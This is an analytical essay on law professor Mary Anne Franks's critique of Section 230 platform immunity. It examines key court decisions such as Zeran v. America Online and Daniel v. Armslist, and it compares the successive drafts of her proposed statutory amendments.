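# Mary Anne Franks on Section 230: her critique of platform immunity and her proposed reforms

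## What is Section 230, and how did Mary Anne Franks come to criticise it?

Section 230 (47 U.S.C. § 230) is a United States law that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress passed it in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. If someone lies about a neighbour on a social network, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote the lie but generally not the network. The law protects any "interactive computer service", a term that covers search engines, marketplaces, review sites, message boards and almost anything else now called a platform.

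Mary Anne Franks is a law professor at George Washington University and president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that works against online abuse. She has argued for more than a decade that courts read Section 230 too broadly, protecting companies that ignore abuse and even companies that make money from it. She objects to the immunity, which defeats a claim whatever its merits. A platform that lost its immunity would not automatically be liable, because the person suing would still have to prove that the platform had done something for which it is legally liable.

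### The text

Paragraph (c)(1) of Section 230, officially titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, bars courts from treating a provider or user of an interactive computer service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." An information content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the material. A platform that helps create a post is therefore a content provider for that post and cannot claim the protection. A newspaper's website is protected for its readers' comments but not for the newspaper's own articles.

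Under paragraph (c)(2), a platform is not liable for restricting access, voluntarily and in good faith, to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It is also not liable for giving other people the tools to filter out such material. Roughly, (c)(1) covers claims over content that a platform keeps online, and (c)(2) covers claims over content that it removes. But according to the Congressional Research Service's overview, *Section 230* (2024), courts have also used (c)(1) to dismiss complaints about removals, and a platform relying on (c)(1) does not have to show good faith.

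The leave-up provision protects a defendant only if the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else. Judges have found that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist all meet the first condition, and libraries and employers that provide computer access can too, so most of the litigation is about the other two.

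Subsection (e) lists the laws that Section 230 does not affect. Federal prosecutors can charge a platform with any federal crime. Copyright and trademark owners can sue because intellectual property law is exempt. Federal communications privacy law and similar state laws also continue to apply. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking, which allows certain federal civil claims by victims and certain state prosecutions. States may also enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but no one can be held liable under a state law that conflicts with it. This last rule has a broad effect because defamation, negligence, invasion of privacy and most crimes are mainly matters of state law.

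### The two cases behind the statute

American defamation law had long distinguished publishers from distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for a defamatory statement it prints as if it had made the statement itself. A distributor, such as a bookshop, library or newsstand, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. In the early 1990s it was unclear whether an online service counted as a publisher or a distributor.

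The first answer came in a case against CompuServe, an early online service that carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter of gossip about the television business. Rumorville called a rival product a "new start-up scam", and the rival's owners sued both CompuServe and the man behind the newsletter. In *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc*, Judge Leisure (1991) compared the company to a library, because it had no opportunity to review Rumorville before the publisher uploaded it and an outside contractor managed the forum where it appeared. He therefore applied the test for distributors, which was whether CompuServe knew or had reason to know of the statements. The plaintiffs offered no specific facts suggesting it did, and CompuServe won.

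Prodigy, a competitor with at least two million subscribers, advertised itself as family-oriented and compared itself to a newspaper. Its software screened every posting for offensive language, and it contracted with "Board Leaders" who could delete messages that broke its guidelines. When an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, the firm sued for $200 million. Prodigy protested that it could not review 60,000 messages a day by hand. Justice Ain (1995) of a New York trial court nevertheless classed it as a publisher in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. He wrote that Prodigy had made a "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control, and that greater liability came with that choice.

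Together, the rulings seemed to punish moderation. Prodigy, which tried to keep its boards clean, faced a stricter standard than CompuServe, which had little control over what it carried. A cautious company would have concluded that it was safer not to review content. Ain anticipated this objection and rejected it, arguing that customers who wanted a supervised service would pay enough to cover the added risk.

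The judge had ruled only on whether Prodigy counted as a publisher and whether the Board Leader acted as its agent. His ruling was never tested, because Stratton Oakmont agreed to drop the suit in October 1995, according to *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995), a notice from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Many later accounts, including Franks's, say the court held Prodigy liable, but it had not decided that question.

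In August 1995 Representative Christopher Cox told the House that the ruling against Prodigy in *Stratton Oakmont* was "backward", and he and Representative Ron Wyden proposed the amendment that became Section 230. The committee that settled the final text named overruling that decision as one of its specific purposes. Cox told the House that the amendment was also meant to keep the federal government from regulating content on the internet. Each side in the later dispute can cite the statute's declarations of policy, which reflect both aims. They support a market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", but also better filtering tools and vigorous enforcement of criminal laws against online stalking and harassment.

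Franks relies most on the heading of subsection (c), which refers to protection for "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening. A Good Samaritan law protects people who volunteer help from being sued if the attempt causes harm, as when a passer-by breaks a stranger's rib while trying to revive them. Franks (2023) describes Section 230 as a law of this type for the internet in *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, which she prepared for a House hearing in April 2024 despite the year on its cover. On that description, the take-down provision is central to the statute, but the courts have based almost all their case law on the leave-up provision.

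### Zeran v. America Online

They began to do so in a case about a hoax. On 25 April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack, with instructions to call "Ken" at a Seattle number. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement. He could not change his number because he ran his business from home and depended on it. He called AOL, and an employee promised to remove the posting, but more postings followed. By 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes, and the death threats multiplied after an Oklahoma City radio announcer read the advertisement on air.

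Zeran sued AOL for negligence. He conceded, in effect, that Section 230 barred any claim against AOL as a publisher. But he argued that the statute used only the word "publisher" and so left distributors' liability intact. A distributor that knows of a defamatory statement is liable for it, and Zeran had told AOL about the postings.

Writing for a unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) rejected the argument in *Zeran v. America Online*. He reasoned that distributor liability is a subset of publisher liability, since nobody can be liable for defamation without having published something. Once AOL received a complaint, it had to decide whether to keep or withdraw the posting, as a publisher would. He concluded that Section 230 barred lawsuits over the "traditional editorial functions" of a publisher,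 which include choosing to run an item, hold it back, change it or take it down.

Wilkinson also gave practical reasons. A platform that became liable upon notice would have to investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about it. Since it would risk a lawsuit only by leaving a message up, it would tend to remove whatever anyone complained about, true or false. Anyone who disliked a post could exploit this simply by complaining. A platform that screened its own boards would also learn of more defamatory messages and face more claims, which would restore the disincentive to screening that Congress had set out to remove. Wilkinson observed that the original author of a defamatory message remains accountable, but Zeran never sued that author, whom the court described only as unidentified.

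*Zeran* was the first federal appeals decision on the scope of (c)(1), and the other appeals courts largely adopted its reasoning and applied it well beyond defamation. The Congressional Research Service lists cases in which courts used (c)(1) to bar claims of housing discrimination, claims under sex trafficking statutes before the 2018 amendment, and a negligence claim against MySpace by a girl who alleged that a man she met through the site had sexually assaulted her. Some judges have since expressed doubts, including Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas in 2020. Franks believes the misreading of (c)(1) began with *Zeran*.

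### Why early dismissal matters

A plaintiff starts a civil lawsuit by filing a complaint, which sets out what the plaintiff alleges the defendant did and why the law forbids it. The defendant can reply with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case at once because the plaintiff would be entitled to nothing even if every allegation were true. If the judge refuses, the case usually moves on to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Discovery is slow and expensive, and it can make a company's internal records public.

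An immunity is most useful to a defendant early in a lawsuit, before evidence-gathering and trial. Zeran lost on a motion for judgment on the pleadings, which is closely related to a motion to dismiss. The court ruled against him even though it assumed his account was true, so it never had to decide the disputed date on which AOL took down the first posting.

Critics and defenders of Section 230 agree that its power lies in getting lawsuits dismissed early. Franks considers this the main injury, because few suits survive a motion to dismiss on Section 230 grounds and the public never sees the evidence that discovery would have produced. She holds that litigation has value even for plaintiffs who lose. In Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, a running file of commentary on the technology site Techdirt, Mike Masnick calls early dismissal the law's true benefit, because it disposes of "bogus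 cases" before they can do damage. He was writing in August 2026 against a new ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not confer immunity from being sued. A company with only a defence cannot object to the litigation itself, and may have to go through much more of it than a company with immunity would before the defence succeeds.

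### The First Amendment

People often confuse Section 230 with the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects freedom of speech. The First Amendment restrains government, not private companies, so a social network that deletes a post has not violated the author's constitutional rights. The network also has First Amendment rights, which Franks defends by opposing any law that would force platforms to carry speech they would rather remove.

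Some speech also falls outside the First Amendment's protection, including true threats, incitement to imminent violence, obscenity and many defamatory falsehoods. A court can order the speaker to pay damages for such speech. If someone sues the platform, the court usually turns to Section 230 first to decide whether the platform can be held liable.

Without Section 230, platforms would still have some constitutional protection. Leisure traced the rule that distributors must know about the content to be liable for it to *Smith v. California*, a 1959 Supreme Court decision. It struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books whether or not they knew the contents. The Congressional Research Service judges that the First Amendment's protection is probably narrower than the protection courts now find in Section 230. Much of the later argument is about how much narrower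 it is.

### Franks's path to Section 230

Franks came to Section 230 through her work on nonconsensual intimate imagery (often called "revenge porn"), meaning sexual pictures or videos distributed without the consent of the person they show. According to George Washington University Law School's *Mary Anne Franks*, she drafted the first model criminal statute on the subject in 2013, and it became the template for multiple state laws. The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm*, a 2026 article in a Yale student magazine, credits the model statute with shaping laws in all fifty states and the federal Take It Down Act of 2025.

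The exceptions in subsection (e) show why this work led her to Section 230. They exempt federal criminal law but not state criminal law. A state that adopted a statute like hers could prosecute the man who posted his former girlfriend's pictures, but Section 230 would be an obstacle to prosecuting a website for hosting them. It would also be an obstacle if the woman sued the website under state privacy law.

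Franks addressed the statute directly in "The Lawless Internet?", a Huffington Post article from the winter of 2013–14 about common misconceptions of the law. On 10 November 2017, two days before the twentieth anniversary of *Zeran*, the legal newspaper *The Recorder* published her article "Moral Hazard on Stilts". In it she borrowed the economic term "moral hazard", which means the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. Her book *The Cult of the Constitution* (2019) made the argument part of a wider critique of American devotion to guns and free speech.

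She then wrote *The Internet As A Speech Machine and Other Myths Confounding Section 230* (2020) with Danielle Citron, the law professor who coined the phrase "cyber civil rights". In it, they challenged the assumption that whatever people do online is speech. Franks discussed her claim that the law continues a long tradition of marginalising the most vulnerable in *Mary Anne Franks on Section 230*, a Lawfare podcast interview about a further paper, "Section 230 and the Anti-Social Contract".

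Franks testified to Congress about Section 230 in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Between the last two appearances, the Supreme Court had the chance to rule on how far the statute reaches in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but left the question open. In 2024 she told a House subcommittee that it was now up to Congress to correct the courts.

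## Why does Franks say the courts have misread the law?

Franks begins with an old rule of American tort law, the law of civil wrongs. A bystander generally has no duty to rescue a stranger, but anyone who chooses to help takes on a duty of care, and the stranger can sue if the help does harm. This rule favoured people who did nothing, so every state has since passed a Good Samaritan law to remove the penalty for helping. Franks reads Section 230 as the same remedy for the internet.

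The take-down provision, which she treats as central, protects only platforms that act in good faith against harmful material. Yet courts give equivalent protection under the leave-up provision to platforms that do nothing. Franks concludes that the law no longer rewards platforms for helping. In her version of the parable of the Good Samaritan, the courts protect the priest and the Levite who ignored the injured man, and also passers-by who charge a crowd to look at him.

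### Judge Easterbrook and the "do-nothing option"

Her best judicial support comes from Frank Easterbrook, a judge on the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court, in a case brought by college athletes who had been filmed by hidden cameras in locker rooms and showers. Several businesses sold the tapes, partly online. The athletes won a judgment of more than $500 million against sellers who never appeared in court, but they had little prospect of collecting it, so they sued the companies that hosted the sellers' websites. One host, GTE, had a contractual right to inspect sites and cut off customers who broke the law. The athletes alleged that GTE had a policy of never using this right.

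Easterbrook (2003), in *Doe v. GTE Corporation*, noted that four other appeals courts would have dismissed such claims under (c)(1). Under their reading, a host would escape liability whether or not it took precautions. Because precautions cost money and drive away paying customers, he expected hosts to take "the do-nothing option", an odd result for a provision headed "Good Samaritan". He sketched two alternatives. Perhaps (c)(1) only defines who qualifies for the protection in (c)(2), which would include services that host other people's material but not those that created it. Or it might bar only claims that depend on treating the host as a publisher, such as defamation, and leave states free to regulate hosts in other ways.

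He did not choose between these readings. The athletes had identified no state law that required a web host to protect strangers from its customers, so they lost whichever reading was correct. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2003) therefore described the passage as dicta, remarks that do not bind later courts. Franks quotes the passage without mentioning how the case ended.

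Five years later Easterbrook, whom Franks quotes in support of the Good Samaritan reading, declined to adopt it in a case that it would have decided. In *Chicago Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law v. Craigslist*, a group of civil rights lawyers had sued Craigslist over housing advertisements with phrases such as "NO MINORITIES". Their argument was very close to Franks's: they contended that Section 230(c) was irrelevant to any service that did not filter content. Easterbrook (2008) answered that (c)(1) deals with the liability of publishers and (c)(2) does not, and that he would read each "to do exactly what it says." Craigslist could be liable under housing law only as the publisher of the advertisements, so (c)(1) protected it. He also rejected Craigslist's own claim to a broad immunity.

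The heading does not settle the matter either. In *Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, Franks (2023) cites a 1947 Supreme Court decision on how headings can help identify a law's subject. Easterbrook cited the same decision for the rule that the text prevails when a heading conflicts with it.

The history supports Franks more, but with a complication. Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy over messages that Prodigy had left up. If the take-down provision protects a platform only from the customer whose post it removes, as Easterbrook described it, it would not have helped Prodigy, and Congress needed the leave-up provision to overrule the decision against Prodigy. Franks follows the law professor Benjamin Zipursky in reading the take-down provision more broadly, as preventing courts from holding a platform liable because it tried to moderate. The committee report she quotes fits both readings. The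 committee wanted to overrule decisions that treated services as publishers of other people's content "because they have restricted access to objectionable material." The reference to publishers matches the language of the leave-up provision, but the committee had in mind services that moderated, which fits the broader reading of the take-down provision.

### What "publisher" means

Franks also has a narrower argument, which does not depend on the heading. At a Senate hearing in March 2023, she called "publisher" and "speaker" "terms of art from defamation law" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Platform Accountability*, 2023). She reads (c)(1) as removing only a publisher's liability for repeating someone else's words. It would then bar defamation suits and closely related claims, such as a claim that someone publicised private facts, but not suits for negligence or defective products.

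Even in defamation cases, Franks would allow suits based on distributor liability, because she presumes that Congress deliberately left the word "distributor" out of (c)(1). Wilkinson rejected much the same argument in *Zeran*, but the statute does not define "publisher", so the text allows either view. Justice Clarence Thomas took the same position as Franks in his 2020 statement. H2O's casebook entry *Malwarebytes v. Enigma Software* summarises him as finding no "distributor immunity" in the law.

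In 2022 the court that had decided *Zeran* adopted part of this approach in *Henderson v. Public Data*. Jennifer Bennett, the lawyer who won the case, explained the ruling at the same Senate hearing. The judges took the meaning of "publisher" from defamation law and held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it seeks to hold the company liable for spreading improper information. For example, federal law requires a company that sells an employer a background report to check that the job applicant consented. If an online company fails to check, the applicant can sue, because the claim would be the same even if every word of the report were true. Bennett said that even Google accepted this framework. The framework would allow many suits that older rulings barred, but it does not obviously restore distributor liability, since a suit over a libel that a platform knowingly left up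 still depends on the content being libelous.

### Why a platform might tolerate abuse

Franks's economic argument is that immunity creates a moral hazard. Abuse attracts attention, which platforms sell to advertisers, while moderators and safety features cost money. A company that never pays for the harm has a reason to tolerate it, and a competitor that spends heavily on safety is at a disadvantage. By contrast, car makers can be sued over engines that catch fire, and hospitals over botched operations. Franks often quotes Justice Elena Kagan's question from the oral argument in *Gonzalez*: "Why is it that the tech industry gets a pass?"

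Franks gave the senators the example of a famous footballer accused of rape, who in 2019 posted nude pictures and videos of the alleged victim on Facebook. The company's guidelines called for immediate removal, but a secret policy gave celebrities special treatment. For more than 24 hours, Facebook blocked its own moderators from taking the images down. Users reposted them 6,000 times, and 56 million people saw them. Franks drew these details from internal documents obtained by the *Wall Street Journal*.

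The episode is good evidence that a company may protect a valuable user at someone else's expense. But Facebook also had a rule against such images and staff to enforce it, though no liability had forced it to. Franks and Citron acknowledged in 2020 that the large platforms had banned nonconsensual pornography and threats after pressure from users, advocacy groups and advertisers. Easterbrook's prediction that hosts would do nothing was therefore too simple for companies that depend on respectable advertisers. It fits better for sites whose business is abuse, such as those devoted to "revenge porn".

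### "Information", speech and silence

People use the internet to pay bills, book hotel rooms, shop for dog leashes and sell stolen goods. Franks points out that none of this is speech in the First Amendment sense. She argues that most human conduct raises no free speech question at all, which goes further than the familiar point that the Constitution leaves some speech unprotected. In a dispute over a shop sale, a defendant who invokes free speech must first persuade the court that speech is involved. An online defendant can skip that step by relying on Section 230, which covers "information".

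Franks and Citron linked the problem to the age of the statute. In 1996 the internet was mostly text, and the about 20 million American adults with access used it for less than half an hour a month. By 2019, 293 million Americans were using it, including to shop, find work and meet partners. Franks and Citron argued that it no longer made sense to regard the whole internet as a "speech machine", though it may once have.

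This criticism applies more to Congress than to the courts. Easterbrook observed in the Craigslist case that Congress could have limited (c)(1) to "sexually oriented material". It instead chose "information", which he read as covering housing advertisements, auctions of paintings the Nazis may have stolen, and everything else that third parties post. Franks accepts that the word has this effect, so she wants Congress to replace it with "speech".

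She argues that immunity also reduces speech, because people who suffer online abuse close their accounts and withdraw from public debate. Journalists avoid subjects that attract harassment, and some people who had hoped to run for office decide against it. If she is right, the speech that platforms would remove for fear of lawsuits has to be weighed against the speech that abuse already prevents.

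### Daniel v. Armslist

Franks most readily illustrates the harm of the courts' reading with a case from a suburb of Milwaukee. In October 2012 a court granted Zina Daniel Haughton a restraining order against her husband, Radcliffe, who had assaulted her and threatened to kill her. The order made it illegal for him to possess a gun for four years. He posted on Armslist.com, a site for firearms advertisements, that he wanted a handgun with a high-capacity magazine "asap". He then found an offer from a private seller, Devin Linn, and emailed him through the site. On 20 October they met in a McDonald's car park, where Linn sold him a semiautomatic pistol and ammunition for $500. The next day Haughton walked into the spa where his wife worked, killed her and two other people, wounded four more and shot himself. Zina's daughter, Yasmeen Daniel, saw the shooting.

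Daniel sued Armslist for negligence, among other claims. Licensed dealers must check a buyer's background, but private sellers in Wisconsin do not have to. Armslist let buyers search for private sellers only. It did not require accounts, and it let users flag an advertisement as "overpriced" but not as illegal. Daniel alleged that the company designed the site this way to make illegal sales easier, and that Haughton used it for that reason.

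In *Daniel v. Armslist, LLC* (2019), the Wisconsin Supreme Court dismissed the suit, which a trial judge had dismissed and an appeals court had revived. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack took Daniel's allegations as true and asked whether Armslist had helped to develop Linn's advertisement, which would have made Armslist a content provider. Courts decide this by asking whether the site contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Private gun sales are legal in Wisconsin, so she classed the search filter as a "neutral tool", one that people can use for lawful or unlawful purposes. Federal law permits the missing safeguards but does not require them. What Armslist knew or intended made no difference, because (c)(1) "contains no good faith requirement".

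Roggensack drew on a 2016 ruling for Backpage, a classified advertising site. Traffickers had advertised three people there while they were minors, and the three alleged that Backpage had designed the site to help traffickers, for instance by stripping identifying data from photographs. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, held that Section 230 barred their claims even if that was true. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, the lone dissenter in *Armslist*, instead followed a 2015 ruling in which Washington State's supreme court let a similar suit go ahead. She argued that Daniel was suing over the design of Armslist's site, which the company alone had created, not over anything Linn wrote.

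Franks's organisation had filed a brief in the case along with a group of legal scholars. She and Citron later used the case as their main example of immunity for something that is not speech. They described such marketplaces as taking a cut of the profits, but Daniel's complaint mentioned only advertising revenue. Daniel asked the US Supreme Court to review the ruling, and the Court refused in *Daniel v. Armslist, LLC* (2019).

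Later suits suggest what would have happened without the immunity. Two federal judges in Wisconsin held that Section 230 did not protect Armslist from claims over other killings, one of them also a murder by an estranged husband. Armslist still won both cases, according to *Armslist Loses Two Section 230 Rulings, But Still Defeats Both Lawsuits* (2021), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog. The judges found no plausible allegation that the site's design caused the deaths. The Seventh Circuit also ruled for Armslist in 2023, applying Wisconsin tort law without ruling on Section 230, according to *Armslist Not Liable for Hosting Gun Sale Ads*, on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

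Franks can cite this as proof that losing immunity does not create liability. Goldman takes it as a reminder that Section 230 only produces the same result faster. The suits also weaken her claim about discovery, because the families lost when courts found their complaints inadequate, before any trial of the evidence.

### Gonzalez v. Google

The Supreme Court first took up the scope of Section 230 in a case about recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what a user sees next. Relatives of people killed by the terrorist group ISIS sued Google under anti-terrorism laws. They alleged that YouTube's algorithms had recommended ISIS recruitment videos, as the law firm Jenner & Block explained in *A No-Decision Decision*.

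Franks told the Senate that Section 230 protects some targeted recommendations, rejecting both the claim by some critics of the industry that it never does and the claim by the industry's supporters that it always does. She argued that algorithms are among the best tools for finding and restricting harmful material, and that platforms using them this way are doing what Congress wanted to encourage. Google had allegedly amplified terrorist propaganda, so she would have denied it protection.

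Her distinction follows from the Good Samaritan reading, but it would be hard to apply. A ranking system that pushes one video down pushes others up, so a court would have to decide which effect the lawsuit was about. The words of (c)(1) also do not distinguish between restricting content and amplifying it. The Supreme Court left the question undecided in May 2023 because it concluded that the claims would probably fail regardless.

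### Courts or Congress?

Roggensack was right that (c)(1) contains no good-faith condition. Congress put one in the next paragraph, so it knew how to write one. Franks and Citron conceded in 2020 that the drafters had failed to make the protection depend explicitly on responsible practices, and said this failure had led to the overbroad reading. This concession is in tension with Franks's later testimony that the meaning of (c)(1) is clear to anyone who knows the common law behind it.

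The courts are only partly at fault. Judges cannot fairly be blamed for protecting platforms that do nothing, or for applying "information" to gun advertisements, because the statute's text supports both. Franks has a much stronger case against the way they stretched "publisher" to cover claims about a company's own conduct. She and Easterbrook both note that Section 230(c)(1) never mentions immunity. The Ninth Circuit gave that point a practical consequence in August 2026, when it ruled in *California v. Meta* that a platform cannot appeal immediately when a judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) reports the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the decision.

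To support their reading, Franks and Citron also cited the two men who wrote the statute, Cox and Senator Ron Wyden. They quoted Cox as saying that its purpose was "to help clean up the Internet", that courts had stretched it by citing one another instead of the text, and that sites involved in soliciting unlawful material should not be immune. Wyden had said that companies were supposed to police their platforms responsibly in return for protection. But in *Gonzalez v. Google* the two men filed a brief supporting Google, arguing that Section 230 protects recommendations as it protects other ways of presenting users' content. After the ruling, Wyden said in *Wyden Statement on Gonzalez v. Google and Twitter v. Taamneh Opinions* that most suits blocked by Section 230 would fail without it.

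These positions are compatible because Cox's earlier complaint was about sites that take part in lawbreaking, while the brief defended an ordinary feature of a general-purpose site. His words support Franks's case against a company like Backpage, but neither author supports her view that Google should have lost its protection. Recollections from decades later are also weak evidence of what Congress enacted in 1996.

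Thomas is a more useful ally. He has questioned broad immunity in three opinions, though none is binding because he wrote each when the Court declined to hear a case. In 2020 he urged the Court to consider whether the text "aligns with the current state of immunity enjoyed by Internet platforms", a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Writes in Favor of a Narrow Reading*. Two years later he wrote that it was "hard to see" why a rule about other people's content should protect Facebook from liability for its own acts, a remark Goldman attacked in *Justice Thomas Really, REALLY Wants Section 230 Repealed* (2022). In *Doe v. Snap, Inc* (2024), he contrasted the statute's "narrow focus" with the "sweeping immunity" that lower courts had found in it. Judge James Ho also argued for a narrower reading in July 2026, in a case about a Texas law that required platforms to monitor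 and filter content, but he was writing in dissent, so his opinion isn't binding either. Calvert (2026), in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred*, criticised him for undermining the platforms' safeguards.

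## What exactly would her amendments change?

Franks has proposed several versions of her amendment, and the differences between them could change the outcome of cases. In 2020 she and Citron proposed replacing the word "information" in (c)(1) with "speech". They also listed several ways to exclude bad actors, without choosing one. Congress could withdraw the immunity from services that deliberately leave up clearly unlawful and seriously harmful content, from sites that encourage or mainly host illegal material, or from services that show "deliberate indifference" to it.

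In her House testimony of November 2021, Franks offered a full redraft. The leave-up provision would cover only "speech protected by the First Amendment wholly provided by another information content provider". A platform would lose that protection if it "intentionally encourages, solicits, or generates revenue from this speech". A new paragraph, (c)(3), would deny "the protections of this section" to any platform that showed deliberate indifference to unlawful material or conduct. In 2023 Franks returned to the single word "speech" and moved the indifference test into (c)(1), where it referred to "harm caused by that speech". She gave Congress the same wording in 2024.

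| | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What (c)(1) covers | Speech | Speech protected by the First Amendment | Speech |
| Who must have supplied it | Another content provider | Wholly another content provider | Wholly another content provider |
| Does earning revenue from it end the protection? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indifference to what? | Unlawful content or conduct (one option among several) | Unlawful material or conduct | Harm caused by the speech |
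| What an indifferent platform loses | Protection under Section 230 | All protection under Section 230 | Protection under (c)(1) |

No court has interpreted these drafts, so any account of their effects is an inference from the wording. None of them mentions distributors or defines "publisher", the word she accuses the courts of stretching, so judges could keep reading it as Wilkinson did in *Zeran*.

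### Speech or protected speech?

Franks wants the platform to prove that a case involves speech. A marketplace sued over stolen goods would have to show both that the listing was speech and that someone else supplied it.

The 2021 phrase "protected by the First Amendment" goes much further. A defamatory falsehood is speech, but the Constitution often does not protect it. Platforms would therefore have no immunity for many libels, although Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a libel case. Judges would also have to decide whether the First Amendment protects the speech before applying Section 230, whose main practical value is early dismissal. Since judges take the plaintiff's allegations as true at that stage, a well-pleaded defamation claim would usually survive.

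It is also unclear what the immunity would still do. If the First Amendment protects a post, that protection will usually defeat a lawsuit without Section 230, so the immunity would matter mainly where the Constitution allows some regulation of protected speech. The highest courts of Vermont and Illinois, for example, upheld state laws against nonconsensual intimate images without placing those images outside the First Amendment altogether. If none of Franks's other conditions applied, a website could then argue that the images were "protected" speech and that (c)(1) still covered them, the reverse of what she intends.

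The later drafts avoid most of these problems, because "speech" includes libel. But Franks still said in 2024 that a platform must show that the content is "protected speech", which her proposed text no longer requires. The word "speech" alone would also affect online marketplaces less than she and Citron suggested, because an advertisement is speech, and the First Amendment gives some protection to truthful advertisements for lawful goods.

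### The revenue clause

The revenue clause may be the amendment's most far-reaching part. A social network that sells advertising beside its users' posts arguably earns revenue from all those posts. The word "intentionally" hardly narrows the clause, since companies sell advertising intentionally. On this reading, (c)(1) would mainly protect individuals who share other people's posts and services without advertising, such as a donation-funded encyclopedia or a hobbyist's message board.

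A court could instead require a closer link between the money and the particular post, such as a commission on a sale or a fee for a listing. Franks's explanation suggests the broad reading. In 2021 she told the House that the protection should not extend to speech that a platform "creates, controls, or profits from", and she described advertising as the dominant business model of social media.

The broad reading creates a problem for her Good Samaritan argument. An advertising-funded platform would lose (c)(1) whether it moderated carefully or ignored abuse. A careful platform would keep the take-down provision, but its moderation would no longer give it any protection for the harmful posts it missed. The indifference test would add little for advertising-funded companies, because they would already have lost (c)(1) by selling advertisements.

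### Deliberate indifference

Franks's testimony does not define "deliberate indifference". The phrase is used in lawsuits under Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in schools and colleges that receive federal money. In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), a girl's school had allegedly done little about months of sexual harassment by a classmate. The Supreme Court held that a school can be liable for sexual harassment by a student only if the school actually knew about the harassment and responded in a clearly unreasonable way. The harassment must also be severe enough to deprive the victim of access to education.

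If judges gave the phrase the same meaning in Section 230, a platform that made an honest mistake, or that merely should have known about a post, would not be deliberately indifferent. The test would therefore be harder for a plaintiff to meet than the one for distributor liability.

Franks and Citron argued that the 2018 sex-trafficking exception encouraged some platforms to remove everything related to sex and others to avoid learning what they hosted. A deliberate indifference test also depends on what a platform knows, so a platform could try to avoid a finding of indifference in the same two ways, unless courts treated a refusal to look as indifference.

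Changing "unlawful" to "harm" widens the test in one respect. Thousands of people mocking a teenager may do serious harm even if none of them breaks the law. Under the later drafts, a platform that knowingly ignored the mockery could lose its immunity, although the teenager would still need a valid legal claim.

In another respect, the later drafts are narrower because they cover only harm caused by the speech at issue in the lawsuit. The 2021 paragraph has no such limit, so a platform that ignored illegal gun sales might lose its immunity in an unrelated libel case. Read literally, the paragraph would also deny that platform the take-down provision, which protects the removals that Franks wants to encourage.

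### Armslist and an ignored complaint

The amendments might not have changed the result in *Daniel v. Armslist*. Private gun sales were legal in Wisconsin, so Linn's advertisement was probably protected speech, and Linn had written it himself. Under both the 2021 and the 2024 texts, the case would depend on revenue and indifference. The site's alleged advertising revenue would satisfy the broad reading of the revenue clause. Indifference would be harder to establish, because knowing that some buyers are dangerous is different from knowing about Haughton.

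The 2024 text would also require the court to ask whether the advertisement caused the harm. Daniel would have had a better chance of getting past Section 230, but would then have faced the tort law obstacles that defeated other families' suits against Armslist.

The amendments would make more difference to a victim whose complaints a site ignores. Franks and Citron imagined a pornography site with hundreds of thousands of videos and a written ban on nonconsensual images. A user posts a woman's nude photograph and home address. She reports the post at once, but the site leaves it up for three weeks. Strangers come to her house demanding sex, and one of them breaks in.

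If the site also sells advertising, it would probably lose its immunity under either draft, because its failure to act on her report is strong evidence of indifference to both unlawful material and harm. She would still have to prove a claim such as publicising private facts, but the site could not use Section 230 to have the case dismissed at the start.

Citron's *How to Fix Section 230* describes a real lawsuit similar to this example. A man named Herrick alleged that someone was impersonating him on the dating app Grindr and posting nude images of him. Grindr had received more than 100 emails about it, but the court dismissed the suit before anyone could examine the company's practices.

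### The "reasonable steps" alternative

In 2017 Citron and Benjamin Wittes, a founder of Lawfare, proposed letting a platform keep its immunity if it took "reasonable steps" against unlawful uses of its service. The court would assess the platform's practices as a whole, so a site with generally sound practices could keep its protection even if it failed one victim. Franks's indifference test focuses more on what the platform did about the particular harm.

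The imaginary pornography site would probably fail the reasonable-steps test as well. It had a rule and a way to report abuse, but it offered no evidence that anyone acted on the reports.

Eric Goldman objected that "amorphous eligibility standards" would make litigation less predictable and require long, expensive inquiries into a defendant's conduct. Franks and Citron replied that judges already apply reasonableness standards throughout tort law and when they review police searches. But Citron later accepted much of the objection, acknowledging that her proposal with Wittes would prevent early dismissals, because the parties would dispute the facts, and that companies could not be certain which precautions were enough.

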